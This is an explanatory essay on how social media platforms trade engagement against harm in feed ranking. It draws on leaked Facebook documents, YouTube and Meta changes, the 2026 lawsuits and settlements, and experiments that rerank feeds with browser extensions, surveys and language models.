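A company could also reduce the noise by using a classifier to score every post for harm instead of waiting for rare flags. Meta already has a language model analyse every public Reel and feed post on Instagram, and can use the results in both ranking and policy enforcement. But if teams ship only changes that look safe by the classifier's scores, they will increasingly ship ones whose harm it can't detect.

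### Keeping some users on the old feed

A long-running control group is better at detecting slow drift. The company withholds a whole year's changes from a small share of users and compares those users with everyone else. Twitter, for example, kept 1% of its users on a chronological feed after it introduced ranking in 2016. In the hypothetical case, 5 million views in each group would be more than enough, because a 22% rise in exposure is about 11 times the difference that chance would typically produce.

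The comparison wouldn't show which of the 20 changes caused the rise, and undoing all of them would give up the 10% gain in engagement. The comparison could also understate the effect, because the changes can affect people in the control group. If the new ranking encourages authors to write more provocative posts, the control group sees those posts too. If a user who gets the changes believes the recycling rumour and repeats it to a neighbour in the control group, the harm appears in both groups. Any harm to the referee would be missed entirely, because he has no account and is in neither group.

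### Paying people to reduce harm

A company could also tie bonuses to exposure. This addresses Holmström and Milgrom's problem directly, but if the measure is noisy, people's pay will depend partly on chance. In the invented case, a change that raises exposure by 1% would appear to lower it in about three tests out of ten, and the team would then earn a bonus for a change that made things worse. Basing bonuses on the result of the year-long control group would be much fairer.

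A bonus also gives people a reason to improve the measure without reducing the harm. If exposure counts only posts that users reported, moving the report button two taps deeper into a menu will lower the measured exposure. The company can guard against this by having a separate group review a random sample of views, including views of posts that nobody reported. But reviewers are expensive, and they can judge only what appears on the screen, so they would pass each of the teenager's breakfast videos.

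Managers still have to decide how large the bonus for engagement is relative to the penalty for exposure. Each of the 20 changes adds half a percentage point of engagement and one percentage point of exposure. The team will earn more by shipping all 20 unless a point of exposure reduces its pay by more than half of what a point of engagement adds.

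## What happened to penalties inside companies that ranked for engagement?

The fullest record of how a company handles these trade-offs comes from Facebook. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, gave a large set of internal documents to Congress and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some are now public, and journalists have described many more. They cover several years in which staff proposed penalties for angry or false posts and managers decided how much engagement the company would give up to apply those penalties.

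### Thirty points for a comment

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour interaction with friends and family over professionally made content. He said this would be better for people's well-being, and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article drawing on the leaked documents, reports another, less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

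The new ranking aimed to produce as many "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) as possible. An internal points system counted them.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the two people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries to help set the weights, according to a company document described in a CNN story carried by KVIA. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, which supports giving extra points for friends but offers little support for counting a comment as 30 likes.

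Suppose the bin schedule gets 40 likes and one thank-you comment, for a total of 40 + 30 = 70 points. The recycling rumour gets 10 likes, 5 angry reactions and 12 comments, most of them calling the author a liar, for a total of 10 + 25 + 360 = 395 points.

Managers also used MSI to judge changes to the feed, so anyone who proposed a penalty for angry threads was proposing to lower the project's measure of success.

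The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, while time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, but in repeated surveys that summer, many also said the quality of their feeds had declined.

### What staff and political parties reported

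Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry posts. In internal memos, researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook a similar complaint. One of BuzzFeed's biggest successes under the new system was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Peretti had a business interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018.

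In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that a Polish political party's social media team estimated the change had shifted the party's posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. According to a leaked passage that Milli and colleagues quote, parties felt the algorithm had "forced them to skew negative", which led them into more extreme policy positions.

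These are the parties' own estimates, and a party that has become more hostile has a reason to blame the software. Still, they were admitting to conduct that made them look bad, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. The evidence from Spain is much weaker. A security firm found that insults and threats on public political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before Facebook changed its ranking.

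Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an internal post from autumn 2021, a Facebook executive added that polarization had fallen in several countries where many people use social media, and that the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook had fallen to about 0.05%. These are fair answers to the charge that Facebook is the main cause of political division, but staff had made a narrower claim in their memos, that the ranking rewarded angry and false posts. The hate speech figure doesn't answer that claim, because a party can constantly attack its opponents without breaking Facebook's rules.

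### Reshares: what Facebook changed and what it refused

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed showing fewer "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Staff later focused on downstream MSI, a term that raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along the chain would comment on it or share it. The feed might therefore show someone the recycling rumour mainly because of how their friends' friends were expected to respond. The term counted other people's engagement but no other effect on them.

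In early tests, reducing this term for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other posts. She briefed Zuckerberg in April 2020 and wrote in a memo afterward that he was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

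The memo is a colleague's account of what Zuckerberg said, but she wrote it at the time, for people who could have corrected her. If it is accurate, his rule set a limit on lost engagement rather than on harm. The company would reduce harm only as far as it could without a material loss of engagement.

Limiting the change to politics and health also left gaps. In Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal notice, staff explained that the classifier for political content missed a lot in many countries at risk of violence. They planned a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the US, with three changes that didn't depend on recognising what a post was about:

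- slowing down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares
- demoting posts that were two or more reshares from the original
- removing the downstream term for every post

Each change would go to about 1% of users, and another 1% would serve as the control group. Staff would measure inflammatory content and misinformation, as well as MSI and the number of sessions. They had already used the second change in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, where they found that it reduced inflammatory content.

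The notice describes all three as tools for crises. There is a reasonable argument for limiting them that way, since a limit on reshares slows an appeal for a missing child as much as it slows a rumour, and a government facing riots may have reason to accept that when a country that isn't in crisis doesn't. But misinformation also spreads through reshares in countries that aren't in crisis, and the reported objection to a wider launch was the possible loss of MSI.

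Facebook went further in August 2021, announcing wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Jonathan Stray, one of Cunningham's co-authors on the workshop paper, said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that two other platforms had made similar changes. He couldn't name them because the workshop was confidential.

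### The angry reaction

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on the same leak, gives an unusually complete history of a single ranking weight. From 2017 Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. It reduced the weight to four likes in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

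That year staff proposed that several reactions, including "angry", "wow" and "haha", count for no more than a like, or for nothing. At the last minute managers decided against doing this worldwide. An employee later explained this as caution about treating some emotions differently from others, without mentioning concern about engagement. Staff disagreed about anger, and one pointed out that posts that make people angry may be essential to a protest movement against a corrupt government.

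In 2020 further research found that users disliked getting angry reactions on their posts. Facebook first reduced the weight of every reaction in its ranking to 1.5 likes, and in September it reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, according to the company's data scientists, and their activity on Facebook didn't change.

Angry reactions were relatively rare, which may explain why removing them from the score had so little downside. People clicked the angry face 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times, or about 147 likes for each angry reaction. Even when each angry reaction counted as much as five likes, angry reactions together carried only about 3% as much weight as likes. Removing them would barely have changed the score of an ordinary post, but it would have greatly lowered the scores of the few posts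 that drew most of the anger. Facebook also raised the weights on "love" and "sad" at about the same time and stopped counting one-character comments, so removing the angry reaction may not account for all of the improvement.

### A penalty that failed on the biggest posts

One of Facebook's existing demotions halved a post's score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as high as a billion, so they could stay at the top of the feed even after the penalty. Reducing a score of a billion to the average would have taken about 22 halvings.

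This failure was technical in that a ceiling on scores would have made the penalty work, and it could happen without anyone wanting harmful posts to rank highly. But the high scores came from weights that managers had chosen to promote certain kinds of engagement. To encourage live video, for example, Facebook gave it a weight of up to 600, which contributed to the very rapid spread of several low-quality videos, according to an internal document.

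### Emergency measures around the 2020 election

Before and after the US election of November 2020, Facebook used what it called "break glass" measures. One limited the distribution of live videos that Facebook's systems predicted might be about the election. In an internal post, the company called such measures blunt instruments and admitted that they affected a lot of ordinary content, some of which had nothing to do with the election.

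Facebook withdrew measures as it judged that conditions were returning to normal. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, it brought some back and capped the weight on live video at 60, a tenth of its previous maximum. It kept some measures until February and permanently stopped recommending political groups. Critics, including Haugen, have argued that the company contributed to the attack by relaxing the measures too soon, which Facebook denies. Managers turned to the measures again within hours or days, which is good evidence that they expected them to help, but not that the measures would have prevented the attack. Neither account gives a measured effect on harm or engagement.

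Reputation also influenced these decisions. Some 2020 documents described by Gizmodo Australia discuss the risk that acting too quickly or too hard against misinformation would bring more accusations of censorship. A company that judged itself only by engagement would have had less reason to worry about such accusations.

### YouTube's borderline videos

YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos and fewer that misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures. It said the change would affect less than 1% of its videos. In December it reported that it had made more than 30 changes, and that people in the US were spending an average of 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to.

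This is a large reduction, and no law required YouTube to make it. But the figure comes from YouTube and depends on its own definition of borderline. It also leaves out subscribers, who could still see the videos, and people who arrived by a link or a search. YouTube didn't publish the effect on total watch time alongside the figure. If the videos made up a tiny part of all viewing, even a 70% cut could have reduced total watch time very little.

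In a test that year, Facebook removed the quality terms, such as predictions of clickbait, from some users' feeds. According to Stray, those users ended up using Facebook less. Ravi Iyer, Stray's co-author and a former Meta employee, told Hendrix that such protections reduce engagement at first and that the benefit took two years to appear. A team with a six-month target would have had good reason to drop them before then.

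### Meta's reversal in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checking in the US with notes written by users. This also ended the demotions there that followed a fact-checker's "false" rating. Meta said it would drop most of its demotions of posts that its systems only suspected of breaking a rule, and that it would again show more political content to people who seemed to want it.

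Meta justified this decision by saying its systems were making too many mistakes and limiting legitimate debate. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been wrong. It did not present the decision as a way to raise engagement. The announcement came two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, and many critics saw it as an attempt to please him. Either reason could explain the decision without any change in how Meta valued engagement.

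Early figures in Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 showed that mistaken enforcement in the US had fallen by about half. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta called both increases small and attributed the one in bullying and harassment to a spike in March.

Graphic content rose from six or seven views in every 10,000 to nine, which is a large proportional increase. The rise could still have had other causes, because the figures have no control group and aren't limited to the US. They also count only content that breaks Meta's rules, some of which Meta had just relaxed. They therefore leave out false claims that break no rule, which were most of what fact-checkers dealt with. The best evidence on those claims is still the gap between the number of crowd notes in the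 US and the number of fact-check labels in the EU, but that gap doesn't measure how many people saw or believed anything false.

### What the 2026 trials revealed

Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued social media companies over harm to minors, and the first cases reached juries in 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. argued that the companies behind Instagram and YouTube had deliberately made them addictive. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. The companies answered that nobody could blame their services for complex mental health problems.

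According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the woman's lawyers showed the jury internal documents in which Zuckerberg and other executives described efforts to attract children and teenagers and keep them on Meta's platforms. The documents bear on Zuckerberg's denial to Congress that increasing the time people spend was ever Facebook's goal. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, find the denial hard to believe and point out that the company warns investors that lower engagement could harm its revenue. That warning doesn't show that engineers had a target, and a company can try to keep teenagers as users without setting a target for minutes. But a company that earns money from each minute has a reason to increase time spent even without a written target.

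Good Morning America reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, rejected the word "addiction" in his testimony but accepted that "problematic use" was real, describing it as spending too much time on the app. By that definition, the harm is too much engagement, so penalizing particular posts would not remove it unless the penalty also made the feed less absorbing.

On 25 March the jury found against both companies. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. The plaintiff's lawyers told MLex that ten jurors sided with her and two with the companies. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

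A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety. In August, a court there added a $567 million order that also limits under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day. The first federal case brought by a school district was settled in May. The next is due in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the companies.

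The largest case opened in Oakland in August. More than two dozen states alleged that Meta had put profit before safety and hidden what it knew about harm to children, while Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry. About a week later, Meta settled with almost every state without admitting wrongdoing. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) calculates from the settlement's exhibits that Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion, mostly in ten yearly instalments. Even at the maximum, each instalment is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

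Most of the new rules limit how long teenagers use the apps. Meta must cut teenagers off after two hours a day unless a parent agrees to more, and must block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Time spent on messages or on videos of at least 22 minutes doesn't count toward the two hours, which gives Meta a reason to promote longer videos.

Two terms do concern ranking. By late December 2026, Meta must let teenagers choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow as their default. It must also keep interrupting repeated exposure to certain subjects that are acceptable in a single post, including nutrition and weight loss. This resembles the case of the teenager's forty videos a day about skipping breakfast. Meta says it already does this on Instagram, so the term mainly makes it harder for the company to stop.

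The privacy group EPIC objects that the settlement leaves the underlying system in place, because Meta can still use behavioural data to hold people's attention and teenagers have to opt in to the chronological feed. EPIC is right about the ranking formula, since the settlement doesn't require any penalty or weight in it. But EPIC underrates the time limit, because Meta has less to gain from making a feed hard to leave if the feed must stop after two hours.

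### What the leaks and lawsuits leave out

The penalties that survived usually reduced measured engagement only slightly, or applied to a narrow subject, a few countries or a few months. The documents describe in detail what happened to only one broad proposal, the change to reshares, which stalled because it might reduce meaningful social interactions (MSI). We would expect this pattern if a company judges its penalties by engagement, but also if broad penalties do more damage to harmless posts. The documents rarely contain enough data to distinguish between the two explanations.

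The leaked documents are also a biased sample. Haugen was trying to expose a problem, and an employee whose proposal is refused has more reason to write an indignant memo than one whose proposal is accepted. The 2019 test that removed Facebook's quality terms shows that many penalties were already running without attracting attention. The published documents are also incomplete. Cameron and colleagues left out two parts of a series explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information.

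No leak comparable to Facebook's exists for YouTube, TikTok or Snapchat. Facebook therefore looks worse than these companies, though their staff may have written similar memos. YouTube's reduction in borderline videos might also look less impressive if its rejected proposals were public.

Court records have a different weakness, because lawyers choose documents to win a case. A judge's summary can also be mistaken for a finding. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a stockholder suit, recounts the 2018 change in detail, but the court had to assume at that stage that the complaint was true. A jury's $6 million award to one woman doesn't show how much of the harm came from the order of posts rather than from notifications or autoplaying videos.

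When a case settles, the trial stops producing evidence. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Mosseri had only begun testifying in Oakland when Meta and the states settled, and that Zuckerberg, whom the jury expected to hear, never testified there.

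## How much engagement does a platform lose by giving weight to other goals?

Leaked Facebook documents show that managers refused changes that might reduce engagement, but the documents rarely include an estimate of the loss. Researchers have since measured the effect on engagement of several kinds of change, with results ranging from a small gain in time spent on X to a loss of about 9% on Facebook.

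How much engagement a platform loses depends on the goal. Giving weight to what viewers say they want may bring them back more often, while protecting other people, such as the football referee, may not benefit the company at all. People often cite evidence about giving weight to viewers' wishes as if it also applied to protecting the referee.

### What engagement ranking selects

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated both sets in random order. According to the fuller account in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 62% of the political tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The share expressing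 hostility toward the author's political opponents was 46%, compared with 38%.

The researchers also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Overall, users rated the tweets the algorithm chose 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, where 0.2 usually counts as a small effect. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower.

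Replies may explain part of this. Epstein and colleagues collected the "For You" and "Following" feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They surveyed the users on 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and scored posts on the same values. Posts from followed accounts generally matched people's stated values, but posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. People mostly liked posts they agreed with and often replied to posts they didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, 404 Media reports, but the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from likes.

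The conflict was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. The study is observational, so it can't show that a lower weight on replies would remove the conflict.

Ranking by stated preference might not make a feed less one-sided. Milli and colleagues sorted about 20 tweets for each user by whether the user wanted more like them. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. A Democrat would have seen fewer attacks on Democrats and about as many on Republicans. Epstein has the same worry about feeds that match people's values.

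A small adjustment, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, worked better. Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied. The adjusted feed satisfied users just as well, since the rule only chose between tweets they had rated equally, and it contained much less divisive content without shutting out opponents. Its effect on engagement is unknown, and the researchers had only 20 tweets per user to choose from, while a platform has thousands.

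### Changing feeds without the company's help

A browser extension is a small program that can alter a web page before the user sees it. Researchers can use one without the platform's permission to reorder a feed and record how people respond.

Three teams have used extensions to reduce hostility. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile political posts down people's feeds. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts and comments. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of promoting constructive posts or reliable news.

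| Experiment | Users and length | Effect on the target | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X; feeds changed for 7 days | Warmth toward the other party up 2.1 points out of 100 | No significant change in the 2024 version; less time in the published one |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 742 on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube; 6 weeks | Average toxicity of text on screen down 73% | Facebook time down 9.2% |
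| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, X and Reddit; 6 months | Gap in warmth between own and other party down 1.5 points | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 |

### Moving hostile posts down

Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to score political posts for eight attitudes, including support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. In the summer of 2024, they tested moving hostile posts down the feed in an experiment with 727 people. Those with the changed feed saw 91% fewer hostile posts and felt slightly warmer toward the other party, although the plausible range ran from almost no change to about four points. In a parallel test with 529 people, moving hostile posts up made people feel cooler toward the other party by a similar amount.

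The 2024 version reports no statistically significant effect on engagement, but the experiment was too small to rule out a loss. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and averaged 1.49 sessions a day, compared with 1.53. Both differences could be due to chance, but the 2.6% difference in sessions is large next to the 0.15% rise from Meta's biggest Reels improvement.

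In a later version, published in *Science* in 2025, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but engaged at slightly higher rates with what they saw, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes. A platform should therefore expect to lose some engagement from this change, but the experiment doesn't establish how much.

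### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found a clearer loss. Their browser extension hid text that a classifier predicted at least three in ten people would consider toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. This removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies in people's browsers. People then spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and saw 2.3 fewer advertisements there, a 27% drop. On Twitter, they saw 6% fewer advertisements.

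At the 2022 American price of $6.72 per thousand views, showing 2.3 fewer advertisements a day reduces revenue by about 1.5 cents per user per day, or $5.64 a year. For 100 million similar users, the loss would be about $560 million a year. It would be smaller if advertisers paid more to appear in a less toxic feed, but the researchers suspect that advertisers don't respond much. After Elon Musk took over Twitter, many advertisers said they were worried about their brands, and the average price fell from $1.75 per thousand views in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, but it recovered to $2.23 in 2024.

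Much of the lost time went to competitors. People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing, mostly on other social media such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic posts on its own risks sending users to rivals that don't. If all the platforms hid such posts, each might lose less because people would have fewer places to go.

In the experiment, what participants wrote themselves also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid any of it. Changing participants' feeds therefore slightly benefited the people who read their posts and comments.

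Engagement dropped, but people may not have missed the hidden posts. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But there was also evidence, though only suggestive, that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones. Swearing made no significant difference. People can open an argument out of curiosity even when they would rather not have seen it, and a platform that measures success by clicks will count this as a success.

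### Promoting constructive posts

Stray and colleagues ran their experiment from September 2024 to February 2025, during and after the US presidential election. Two of the five rankings moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of them also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added stories from 95 credible news sources.

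Averaged over the five rankings, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook, 12 fewer on Reddit and 19 more on X. The toxicity experiment's figures imply that its participants spent about 14 minutes a day on Facebook in a desktop browser. If people in this study used Facebook about as much, the 22-second drop was roughly 2.6% of their time there.

The increase on X suggests that its feed was not on the Pareto front, so X could have had both more engagement and less hostility. This seems to conflict with Piccardi and colleagues' published result, since both experiments changed X feeds in the same election year. People may take longer than a week to adjust, or adding good posts may work better than moving bad ones down. The effect on engagement also depends on the ranking, since posts chosen to appeal to both parties significantly reduced time on X.

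The effect on polarization was small, at 0.027 standard deviations, and polarization was one of ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result this significant about 40% of the time. The result is more believable because all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size. The rankings had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

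People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Adding news reduced polarization most, by 0.044 standard deviations, but it also worsened reported experiences by 0.068. The posts challenging stereotypes had a similar effect on experience. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarization almost as much as adding news, without significantly affecting experience.

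### What extension experiments miss

The extensions worked only in desktop browsers, and most people use social media on their phones. Participants in the toxicity experiment also posted less from Twitter's mobile app, which suggests that they weren't just switching devices. The participants were volunteers, and many soon dropped out. About 17,000 people installed Stray and colleagues' extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout rates didn't differ noticeably between groups, so the comparison is probably fair, but those who stayed may not be typical users.

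The experiments also changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else kept posting as before. If a whole platform made the change, users would have less reason to write hostile posts, which Stray and colleagues expect would increase the benefit. The effect on engagement is harder to predict, because some people would post less and others might start posting again.

None of these experiments shows how many users a platform would keep over several years. Time spent on desktop is a reasonable guide to short-term revenue but not to retention.

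### How the loss grows with the weight

A company can't learn from an experiment with one setting what would happen if it gave the other goal twice as much weight. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, estimated the whole trade-off for political news on Reddit. Moehring used public code showing how Reddit calculated its ranking scores to compare posts that scored just above or just below a competitor. Moving from second to first place increased a post's comments by 43.6%. Moehring then combined such effects with users' commenting habits to simulate other rankings.

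A ranking that promoted comments on credible publishers' articles as much as possible would lose 5.0% of all comments. A milder version would lose 2.0% and achieve more than half of the improvement, raising credible publishers' share of the average user's comments by 6.8 percentage points. Each of those points reduces total comments by about 0.3%, and each further point by more than 0.4%. A platform that gives credibility no weight can therefore gain a good deal by giving it a little. These figures come from a model rather than a live test, and they don't measure return visits.

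The loss is much larger if a platform abandons personalized ranking. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an Indian video platform showed some users random posts instead. They spent 35% less time on the platform over a month and saw 27% fewer toxic posts. Most of the drop in toxic posts came from people using the platform less, and they saw slightly more toxic posts per hour than before.

### Writing the goal in words

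Designers who want to demote conspiracy theories usually have to train a classifier to detect them, but they can instead give a language model a written instruction. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave three language models summaries of the videos that 97 American YouTube users had watched, along with the 30 videos YouTube suggested next. The models then reordered the suggestions.

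When instructed only to match the user's interests, all three models produced more relevant rankings than YouTube's. But two of them also promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos to people who had watched such videos before. A second instruction, to demote this content and broaden the range of topics and viewpoints, greatly reduced the problem in all three models. Relevance fell but stayed above that of YouTube's ranking.

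Whether the change reduces relevance therefore depends on the comparison. The second instruction improved both relevance and safety compared with YouTube's existing feed. But a company that has a better ranking tool will compare the second instruction with the first, which produced somewhat more relevant results.

The researchers measured relevance by how high a ranking placed the video most similar to the one the user watched next. No users saw the new rankings, so their effect on viewing time is unknown. The labels for extreme content were also imperfect, since human reviewers agreed with the language model on only 62% of the videos it marked as problematic.

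### Asking viewers what they want

People can tell what draws them in from what they think a good feed should contain, as young adults did in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026). One way to use this knowledge is to let people adjust their feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), tests with 141 and 250 participants showed that people could build feeds that reflected the values they wanted by setting weights on values such as those in Epstein and colleagues' questionnaire. But Stray told Hendrix that only about 1% or 2% of users use the controls that platforms already offer.

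Companies therefore ask random users short questions and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. By 2024 this was common. YouTube predicted whether viewers would call a video sensationalistic or authoritative, and LinkedIn predicted whether a post shared "knowledge and advice". In their 2024 review, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that giving quality more weight improves long-term retention, although much of the evidence remained private.

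In January 2026, Meta published results for a newer model of this kind. Meta asks some Facebook Reels viewers "How well does this video match your interests?" and the model predicts the answer for every video. Videos with high predicted ratings get a modest boost, and those with low predicted ratings move down. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

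A randomized test of that size is strong evidence that the model increased engagement during the test. Meta also reports that retention improved, but doesn't say by how much, how long the test ran, or how it defined total engagement.

### Asking whether people will come back

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe another Meta model in more detail in *Retentive Relevance*. They showed people a video and asked how likely they were to return to the platform for more like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, then trained a model to estimate p, the probability of a favourable answer. The ranking uses p as follows.

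- If p is above 0.76, the video's score rises by a fixed amount.
- If p is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p), where β is a number that engineers choose.
- If p is between the two cutoffs, the score doesn't change.

If β is 0.5, for example, a video with a p of 0.18 loses 0.10 points, and one with a p of 0.30 loses 0.04. The system is more cautious about boosting than demoting because the cutoffs are set so that about 80% of boosts but only 60% of demotions should be correct.

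In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or three more sessions in every 10,000. The plausible range was 0.004% to 0.056%, so the gain was probably real but could have been close to zero. Viewers skipped slightly less and liked slightly more, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6. The paper labels its changes as both percentages and percentage points, but only a percentage makes sense for sessions. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a two-week test can't show whether users benefit in the longer run.

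The wording of the question mattered. People's answers about whether they would return raised a model's accuracy at predicting who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%. Asking "Was this video worth your time?" or whether the video matched the person's interests didn't significantly improve accuracy. Yet Meta reports that its Reels model improved retention using the question about interests. Both results can be true, because a question that doesn't help predict who will return can still help a feed choose videos that make people more likely to return. People who say they will come back may be regular users who would have returned whatever they watched.

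Companies also choose which tests to publish. If a survey question made people happier but lowered retention, the company would have little reason to announce it. Published results therefore show that surveys can improve retention, but probably overstate how often they do.

### The viewer's wishes and the referee's interests

Bakhshi and colleagues write that putting users at the centre can resolve longstanding trade-offs between growth and responsibility, but their measures mostly concern the viewer. A drop in reports and "not interested" responses means that people saw fewer posts that bothered them. It is weak evidence about posts that please viewers but harm someone else.

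The clip mocking the referee would do well in such a survey. For a fan who laughed at it and wants more, p might be 0.9, so the clip would get the boost. It would also get the boost if the survey asked whether it matched the fan's interests.

Meta's Reels test fits this pattern. Engagement rose by 5.2%, but "integrity violations", Meta's name for content that breaks its rules, fell by only 0.34%. The drop is a welcome side effect, but a company that wanted to protect people other than the viewer would need a separate term for that in its ranking.

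The evidence that such a term reduces engagement is weaker than the evidence that viewer surveys can increase it. The most direct evidence of a reduction comes from the toxicity experiment, which had only 742 volunteers and lasted six weeks. By Iyer's account, Facebook's quality terms took two years to produce a gain, so a short experiment could detect the loss and miss a later gain. The results from X also show that a less hostile feed can hold people's attention longer.

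The long-run evidence doesn't show whether protecting outsiders helps a platform retain users either. Facebook's 2019 test removed all of its quality terms at once, so people may have used the site less because they were tired of misleading headlines. To isolate the effect, a platform would have to switch off only the penalties for abuse and similar harms for a small group of users, then track retention for at least two years. No platform has published such a test, and it would expose more people to abuse while it ran.

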